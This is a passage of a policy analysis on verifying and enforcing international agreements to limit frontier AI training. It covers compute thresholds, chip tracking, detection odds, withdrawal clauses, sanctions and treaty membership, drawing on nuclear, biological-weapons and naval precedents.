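Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors regularly in private and see what their employer has declared, so that they can report false declarations. Rewards and anonymity might encourage more of them to speak. To show how many people know something about a frontier model, the paper counts 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for Gemini. These counts probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

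If each person on a project had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be 71 per cent for a team of 1,254, 25 per cent for a team of 287 and only 3 per cent for a team of 30. Teams may well get smaller, since AI models are taking over more of the engineering.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely heavily on such numbers. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and producing these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. This is not unusual, as nearly 40 per cent of arms-control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University. The Soviet Union joined the convention but greatly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

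In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials publicly voiced their suspicions the next year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

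One insider estimated that Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its height. Over 15 years, that is up to 450,000 person-years of work, during which one publicly known defection revealed the programme's scale. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure each year, compared with 63 per cent under the earlier assumption.

The true figure for an AI project is probably in between. Few Soviet scientists could travel abroad, many knew only their own part of the work, and Western intelligence services may have had sources they never revealed. The convention also had no office where scientists could safely report violations. An AI treaty could create one, although a secret police force would still discourage people from using it.

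Laboratories are also easier to disguise than large data centres. Daley cites the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cluster of 29,000 chips has equally innocent uses, but its power supply and the purchases needed to build it are much harder to hide. A cluster of 290 chips is closer to a fermenter in how easily it can be hidden.

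States accepted a treaty banning biological weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. States also failed to agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, and those tests continued for decades. The test-ban treaty they signed in 1963 covered explosions that other governments could usually detect from outside the testing country. An AI agreement could likewise start by covering only projects too large to hide easily, while its members develop and test the equipment needed to detect smaller ones.

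### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks. They can look for hidden sites as well as hidden training runs without needing permission, and they are better at it than any international body is likely to be. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

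In an agreement led by the United States and China, smaller states could rely on the two to watch each other. That would protect them fairly well if one cheated, but little if both cheated and kept quiet about it. Smaller states would also have to judge accusations based on evidence they could not see, the same difficulty that arose over Iran's nuclear plants.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well they would detect a secret AI project. Their record with weapons programmes is mixed. They found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow years before it opened, but for most of the 1980s they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

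### Several methods together

The methods cover different routes, so adding one does not always raise the chance of catching a particular project.

| Method | Hidden site | Hidden run at a declared site | Needs the state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Yes | No | Yes, except at foreign factories |
| Satellites and power data | Large sites only | No | Mostly not |
| Inspection | If there is a lead | In part | Yes |
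| Monitoring of computers | No | Yes, once the technology works | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | For organised programmes |
| National intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose five methods apply to a project, each has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, and they work independently. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 67 per cent, even though each is weak alone. Over two years, the chance of exposure rises to 89 per cent. If the site is small and undeclared, satellites and computer monitoring contribute almost nothing, and the remaining three methods have a 49 per cent chance of exposing the project within a year.

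The methods also share blind spots. A remote site with a small, loyal staff would be harder to find through satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence alike. The table shows what happens if some projects are invisible to every method. Each method still finds 20 per cent of all projects, but only from among the visible ones.

| Share of projects in a shared blind spot | Each method's chance with the rest | Chance that at least one method finds a project |
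|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 29% | 57% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, five methods together are no better than one. The middle rows matter for deterrence because, in the earlier game with a penalty of 4, racing was no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught was above one half, and a blind spot covering half of all projects is enough to bring the chance below that. A state choosing how to cheat would also look for the blind spot, so the average over all possible projects probably overstates the chance of catching it.

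False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the five methods wrongly flags an honest state 5 per cent of the time in a year, the state has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With ten honest states, the common body would have to deal with two or three false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then, if necessary, carrying out a focused investigation, monitoring more closely or temporarily halting the suspected computers. That seems sensible, but each stage gives a dishonest state more time.

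### Showing that nothing is hidden

Failing to find an undeclared data centre is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose other governments again start by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a secret project. If the five methods are independent and find nothing for a year, that estimate should fall to 1.7 per cent, and after a second year without a detection to 0.6 per cent. But if the methods could never detect 30 per cent of secret projects, the estimate would never fall below about 1.6 per cent, however long the inspectors kept looking.

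Daley accepts this limit and writes of AI verification, "We will not prove the negative." He is more worried about how governments respond to the remaining doubt. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so its rival grows less sure of its compliance and demands more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better technology can speed up this cycle, because an AI system that helps detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For instance, routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments.

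Opponents of an agreement can also exploit doubts about detection, as opponents of a test ban did with seismic readings. The test ban's opponents also stressed the assumptions under which a large underground cavity would best muffle an explosion, while its supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the rest of the test secret.

Daley wants designers to separate evidence of compliance from everything else that monitoring reveals, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors have kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a capable government. He also recommends joint tests of what the equipment detects and what it leaks, before governments commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later nuclear test-ban treaty, a pace he thinks is far too slow for AI.

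In Daley's view, other governments that find a project only after its model has been trained and copied gain information but no warning. The hypothetical model took 52 days to train. Five independent detection methods, each with a 20 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, would together have only a 15 per cent chance of exposing it in that time. If the state first had to spend 18 months building the site, they would have an 81 per cent chance of exposing the project before training began.

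## What threshold treaties miss and what exposure achieves

A government can follow every rule of a threshold treaty and still acquire the capability that worried the negotiators. Better inspection would not help, because inspectors would find no violation.

### Stopping just below the line

In 1922 the five main naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their total tonnage of battleships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers they could build. Few cruisers were that large at the time. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could. Britain, the United States and Japan capped total cruiser tonnage only after negotiating again in London in 1930.

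A limit on single training runs has the same gap. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a state may train twenty models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each without declaring any of them. With the 20,000 H100s from the earlier example, it could then train any one of them past the threshold in about 35 hours.

Developers stopping just short of the line matters much less if the parties set it well below the level they fear, because those developers are then doing what the parties wanted. For the remaining cases, the remedy used in the 1930 London Naval Treaty would work. The parties could add up all of a state's large runs in a year and apply the duties once the total reaches a stated level. This would mean more paperwork, much of it about harmless projects that use a lot of chips.

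### How fast a fixed compute line loses its meaning

The earlier figure of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is at the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP when states sign a treaty, and they set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to leave a hundredfold margin. That margin lasts log 100 / log *g* years, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency.

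| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) | Capability falls below the line after | 16 H100s could reach it in a year's running after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 13½ months | 2.1 years |

The last column uses 16 H100s because that is the most Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. Once that much hardware is enough to train a model that crosses the capability threshold, a limit on compute can no longer prevent it.

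All of these estimates are based on past progress, and a treaty that stopped large experiments would probably slow future progress. But negotiators still have to pick a margin, and the same margin could last barely a year or as long as four.

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A yearly review would be good enough at the 3-fold rate, but at the 60-fold rate the threshold would be almost 60 times too high just before each meeting. The parties could also agree in advance that the threshold falls by a fixed factor every year unless all of them vote to keep it, so that no single state could block the change by refusing to discuss it.

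A lower compute threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, well before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites, because a small enough data centre looks like any other building. At the 3-fold rate, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁴ in about four years, from a level states can probably police to one where detection is very difficult. The parties may end up having to choose between keeping a threshold that is too high to matter and lowering it to a level they cannot enforce.

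Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Officials would track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. An advantage of this approach is that few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

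Restricting research is still the fix with the most serious drawbacks. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and much of the research that makes dangerous models cheaper also makes useful ones cheaper. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would presumably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

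### Capability from use, further training and combination

A model can become more capable without any new pre-training. Suppose it succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts to break into a certain kind of network. An attacker who uses it to make 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. For the imagined model with 400 billion parameters, 100 attempts of a million tokens each take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at the usual rate of two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest compute threshold in any of the proposals described earlier. Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded, which is easy with a computer network and much harder with a pathogen.

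Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. The imagined model needed 20,000 chips for training, but its 800 gigabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore say that authorities may need the power to restrict running models as well as training them. Hospitals, banks and ministries would then have to show a monitor which models they run, and perhaps what they do with them. If the dangerous model were small enough, the rules would cover even owners of small clusters.

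Further training is a little easier to cover. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, a tenth of its limit for a whole training run. Miotti's proposal would require a licence for modifications that raise a model's capability. This would also cover improvements that take little compute, but somebody would have to judge what counts as an improvement.

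Developers can also combine clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. About 18 clusters of 16 H100s could together complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 100 days if they lost no efficiency by working over the internet, though in practice they would lose some. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models this way across continents, at ordinary internet speeds, but only up to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than 400 billion. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run produces. However, a smaller permitted size would bring many more owners under the rules, and a competent cheat might disguise the traffic.

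Finished models can work together as well. One might plan an attack while another writes the code and a third looks for mistakes, even though evaluators had tested each one alone and found it below the threshold. Ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so nobody could test them all. Evaluators could test the combinations developers use, but would miss those users put together later.

### When the risk of exposure deters

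For states that do break the rules, the treaty relies on fear of exposure. Let *G* be what a state gains over compliance if its secret project succeeds unnoticed, after allowing for any harm the project does to the state itself. (In the earlier game, *G* meant the gain before that harm.) Let *L* be what the state loses if others expose the project in time to stop it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating is then worth

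(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

on average, and compliance is worth zero. The state does better by complying if

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If others find out only after the model exists, the state keeps its gain but also incurs the penalty. Cheating is then worth *G* − *pL*, so deterrence requires *p* > *G*/*L*. The earlier game used this version, with a net gain of 2 and a penalty of 4.

| Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Chance of exposure needed if it stops the project | Chance needed if the model already exists |
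|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 43% | 75% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40 | 4 | 91% | Even certainty is not enough |

In the earlier illustration, five independent detection methods together had a 67 per cent chance of exposing a project within a year. They could therefore deter a state that stood to gain up to about twice what it could lose, provided that exposure came in time.

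If leaders believe that the first developer of AGI will leave its rivals behind for good, *G* is enormous to them. The expected loss also shrinks, because a dominant country could ignore sanctions or force others to lift them. No realistic inspection system would deter a government that firmly held this belief.

A milder agreement can make *G* smaller because it leaves less to win by cheating, though it also leaves more of the danger in place. If every state halves its speed, a secret project at full speed gains a six-month lead in a year, compared with a full year's lead if every state stops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. But he expects a speed limit to be harder to agree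 on than a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons.

### Exposure has to come in time

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the 2015 Iran deal, which lengthened Iran's breakout time, as a precedent for designing an AI pause. The aim is to give other governments enough time to notice a breach and respond.

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 20,000 chips at one site, and the run takes 52 days. Other governments notice it after 30 days, wait 14 days for an answer to their request for a visit, and take another 30 to agree on a response. They act on day 74, 22 days after the run has finished. With 5,000 chips, the run would take 208 days, and they would act more than four months before it finished. A cap on chips per site is therefore useful even if it doesn't affect how soon a run is detected, as long as the state can't easily link several sites.

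Once a state has trained the model, it can't undo the breach in a way that others can check. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. Even a government that deleted every copy in good faith couldn't prove it, so its rivals would have to watch its computers for years.

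Even prompt exposure does nothing if nobody acts on it. In August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion on board. British dockyard staff reportedly worked out that the ship was well over 10,000 tons, but the British government seems to have made no public protest. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation.

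### Leaving openly

Exposure is no threat to a state that chooses to break out openly. Most of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) have a withdrawal clause. Several nuclear treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

North Korea used such a clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to visit two suspicious sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002,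 and in January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again, claiming that only one day of the original notice period was left. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Exposure led to a freeze of about eight years. But North Korea had little trade to lose, and a military attack on it would have risked artillery fire on Seoul. Many states do not recognise its withdrawal, and the United States still counts it as being in breach, as Finke notes, but neither position has removed any bombs.

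Withdrawal can also be lawful. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving notice, and faced no sanctions. Japan gave two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Its designers had started work while the treaty still limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

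Finke proposes an AI agreement with a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre. The withdrawal clause is mainly there in case a country outside the agreement catches up, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider realistically could.

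That seems too generous to a state that plans ahead. It could build the data centre and collect the data while still a member, give notice, and start training on the day the notice expired. In the imagined run, the other members would have four months plus 52 days before a finished model existed. A ban on preparations would give them longer, but inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre meant for breakout from an ordinary one. Finke sees a similar problem with any fixed end date, because developers who expect the limits to lapse will prepare early.

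Leaving out the exit clause would not keep a determined state in the treaty either. The general law of treaties usually rules out withdrawal from a treaty that doesn't provide for it, but a government that wants to leave can argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, or leave anyway.

### What the other states can do

Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that expects to stop needing its partners has less reason to protect its reputation, so the agreement also needs material consequences. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

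| Response | When it starts to hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending benefits, such as access to shared models | At once | The state must need what the agreement gave it |
| Stopping the supply of new chips | After a year or more | The state keeps the chips it has |
| Trade and financial sanctions | After months or years | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Releasing the other parties from their limits | When they start to catch up | The race resumes |
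| Sabotage or military strikes | Within days | They could start a war between nuclear powers |

Releasing the other parties is probably the most credible threat. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone gets 2, but it gets −8 if its rival finds out and races too. That makes *G* 2 and *L* 8, so a 20 per cent chance of timely exposure is enough to deter it. The rival would be willing to carry out the threat, because it gets −8 if it races too and −10 if it holds back alone. But carrying out the threat brings back the danger that the treaty was supposed to reduce, including for countries that never raced. The threat also fails if the cheat is already too far ahead to catch.

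Scher and colleagues propose that members disrupt a forbidden project in extreme cases. Barnett concedes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also act against another country's. That is plausible for a strike on a small country, but the American and Chinese governments might well fear war with each other more than they fear the model.

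Finke notes that other proposals would build the consequence into the hardware by giving each party a key to the others' chips, which it could withhold to halt their AI development. This would also work against open breakout, but a government would have to let its rival switch off its most valuable computers.

### The negotiators' doubts

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators about a treaty between the United States and China. They summed up the answers in the title of their post, "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty".

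Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds majority, and in 1999 the comprehensive nuclear test-ban treaty got less than half the votes. Harris and his brother expect a deal only after an "AI Chernobyl", a disaster with a large death toll, and expect Trump and Xi to make it directly with each other. They want the United States to start preparing ways to enforce such a deal now, because they think nobody has the technology to verify it with confidence.

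Harris's doubt about the Senate applies only to agreements submitted to it as treaties. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018 without asking the Senate. A deal between two leaders can be made faster than a treaty, but either leader can abandon it just as fast. Harris does not seem to oppose agreements with China as such. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* cites his position as a sign that more China hawks will favour them. Asia Society also doubts that a single arms-control treaty will emerge, and expects a layered arrangement that takes at least one or two years.

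AI Frontiers takes nearly the opposite view on verification, arguing that a slowdown could start now if the inspectors it wants inside laboratories also had read-only access to the companies' messages and work logs. The disagreement is partly about technology and partly about politics. Inspectors could read work logs now if both governments let them in, but the doubters do not expect that.

Some critics think an agreement would be a mistake even if states could reach one. Dodge and Hochberg, in a National Institute for Public Policy paper (NIPP 2026), argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They compare the cheating they expect with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. Their claim about Beijing's intentions is hard to test. Their point about asymmetry is stronger,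 because *p* is higher in a country with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers. This asymmetry is a good reason to rely on methods that work equally well in a closed society, such as counting chips.

### Stopping the supply of training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published the most detailed answer to the doubters. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call their plan a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models quickly but lack the operations needed for training. Some might have the weights of one approved model built into the circuit. As these chips became plentiful, owners would give up their older ones. Scientists could still use training chips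 at internationally supervised sites.

The plan relies on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that stopping production would therefore be simple. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it feasible, and doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

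If chip production halted, a state that openly broke out of the agreement would keep its chips but have no way to replace or add to them, so its lead might not last. Another argument in the plan is that states are in a repeated game, in which the losses after an agreement collapses can outweigh the immediate gain from cheating. That argument is good unless one successful breakout could settle the contest permanently, because then there would be no later rounds.

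Fithian told Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to pass off as something else. This is convincing for the first years of a pause, but the hope is for a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the feared model needs 100 times Astra's computation, or 10 million chips for five months, then at the 3-fold annual rate about 41,000 chips would be enough after five years and about 170 after ten. The pause could last a decade only if the lack of training chips also slowed research a great deal, or if governments restricted the research itself.

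Existing chips are another weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which analysts could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think closer investigation would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the number Fithian gives for Astra, though probably spread among many owners. Replacing the known chips would also be slow, because new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer to displace the old.

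The researchers studied only the case in which both Washington and Beijing want to pause and can check on each other. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. The short list of suppliers favours the United States, which could restart production much sooner than China because ASML, Zeiss and the leading chip factories are in countries or territories closer to Washington than to Beijing. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for their own inspectors at those factories.

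## What states gain and risk by joining early

A government that helps to write an agreement can bargain for terms such as having its own inspectors at the chip factories. One that joins ten years later usually has to accept the existing text. Early members may also benefit from declaring their chips and data centres before large hidden stocks build up, and from receiving notices and test results that outsiders lack. Each new member can also make staying out more disadvantageous for the remaining states. Past treaties delivered these advantages very unevenly.

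### The 1967 cut-off

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, has two classes of member. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material.

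The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status rewarded states that tested early, even if they joined late. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and entered as a nuclear-weapon state when it joined in 1992. France also joined that year. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify. It has never joined, and its governments call the treaty discriminatory.

An AI agreement with a future cut-off date would encourage the race it was meant to prevent. If only countries that had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028 could keep training at that level, any government with enough chips would hurry to train one before the deadline. The NPT avoided this problem because its cut-off date had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. A past date still creates two classes of member, so a limit that applies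 to every member, whatever it has already built, would be better.

By negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty early, states without nuclear weapons won a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament in good faith. They also won an initial term of 25 years, where the drafts had proposed an unlimited one. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which ended the chance to bargain over its renewal.

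Resentment has made the NPT harder to strengthen, though the treaty still has about 190 members. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused any additional NPT obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it still has not accepted the stronger inspections that most members allow. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

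### Declaring what exists

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and took them apart before it joined the NPT in July 1991. It gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. To check that the list was complete, inspectors had to reconstruct what an enrichment plant had produced over more than a decade. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bomb programme in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of its technical documents. The plant's operating records survived, and South Africa's new openness helped the inspectors a great deal. They found no sign that anything was missing, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

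Even good records leave doubt about how much enriched uranium a plant has made. Inspectors can estimate its output by comparing the uranium-235 that went in with the amount left in the waste. If a plant has processed 400 tonnes of natural uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste's average uranium-235 content comes to 40 kilograms of uranium-235. Each South African bomb contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so an error that small could hide most of the material for one bomb.

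A past training run leaves no waste to measure. The chips remain, but the longer states wait, the more of them there are to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced. If that number doubled every year, a register begun two years later would start with about 4 million untraced chips. At the rate given earlier, 29,000 chips for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, those chips could carry out more than 130 such runs at once.

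Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they see AI's strategic importance. If that is right, a government would give up less by declaring its facilities honestly now than by doing so later. Their draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and requires updates at least every 90 days. An appendix sets out a more detailed schedule, under which the authorities find the largest clusters first.

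| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should have found such clusters by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need for a forbidden run. The draft assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, about two and a half times the rate used in earlier examples. But the appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, much longer than the 120 days in the article itself.

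A government can also get its declaration wrong by accident. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Members should probably be able to correct their first declarations without penalty for a year or so, even though a cheating government could use that time to claim it had just found a site that others were about to expose.

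### Benefits for members only

States outside an agreement also benefit if it prevents a pandemic, so a safer world is not in itself a reason to join. To give states a reason, members need to offer something they can withhold from outsiders, such as information or trade.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force, but its signatories already receive data from about 300 monitoring stations, and several use the data for tsunami warnings. Members of an AI agreement could similarly learn which kinds of software a new model can break into, in time to repair their systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers ordinary members much less. Its technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China, while other members may be told which tests took place and given a summary of the results. A small country would have little reason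 to join for that.

The two leading states have good reason to limit who receives test results. If each government that receives a report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent with two recipients, 18 per cent with 20 and 63 per cent with 100. Every member could be warned about what to repair, while very few would receive details of the attack.

Trade restrictions gave the Montreal Protocol of 1987 much of its force. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members. Later rules also covered CFC exports to non-members and products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. By 2009, every UN member had joined.

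Trade restrictions explain only part of this. Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the threat of restrictions alone had apparently not been enough to persuade them. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas a state that gives up a frontier model may have nothing equivalent to use.

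A simple model of ten equal-sized economies shows why such restrictions become stronger as members join. Following the rules lowers a member's payoff by 2. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.5 for every partner it loses.

| Other states already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
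| 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

In the model, the first state to join loses all its trading partners, so no state wants to be first. Once seven others have joined, a state loses less by joining than by staying out, and the rest should follow. Treaties can avoid the early losses by delaying every duty until enough states have ratified. Before taking effect, the Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. If the treaty in the model took effect only with eight members, a state could ratify early without risking a trade war on its own.

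### Beginning with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore need most of the world to join fairly soon.

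The draft limits training equally for everyone but gives the founders far more power. An Executive Council sets policy by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the council would consist of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". Each of the two can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who may only make recommendations. A member that disliked an amendment could leave, but would have to give up its large chip clusters.

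The council's authority would extend to laboratories in other countries. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Brazilian university with a modest cluster might therefore need permission from the United States and China, although neither country would need Brazil's permission for its own runs.

People could also keep using the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025. Most frontier development took place in the two founding countries, the United States and China, so other members would not be allowed to build equivalents of models that came mainly from their rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the United States would give up its technological lead over China.

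MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive alliance, in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat. Members of such alliances have often tolerated unequal rank. This precedent helps only if other governments already see superintelligence as such a threat, and most have not said so.

Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips but could hardly join a treaty that China had co-founded. The draft's solution comes from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

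Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to the full agreement, as one possible scenario rather than a recommendation. The two governments would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels, notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, while other countries began to disclose information voluntarily. The two governments would adopt limits only after testing ways to verify them.

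The planned US-China incident channel belongs in the later of these two steps, although no pledge about cyberattacks has been made public. The gradual route is easier to accept because, if the talks fail, a government that has only shared information loses much less than one that has stopped training. But the scenario has no deadlines, so two governments satisfied with a hotline could stop there for years while the stock of chips grew.

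### Beginning with the chip suppliers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building on the export controls that the United States and its allies already apply. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that the agency had found compliant could import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

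Cutting off AI chip exports to countries that don't meet the standards needs the active support of only a few governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods in the nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield argues that a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years. A country that met the standards later could start importing again.

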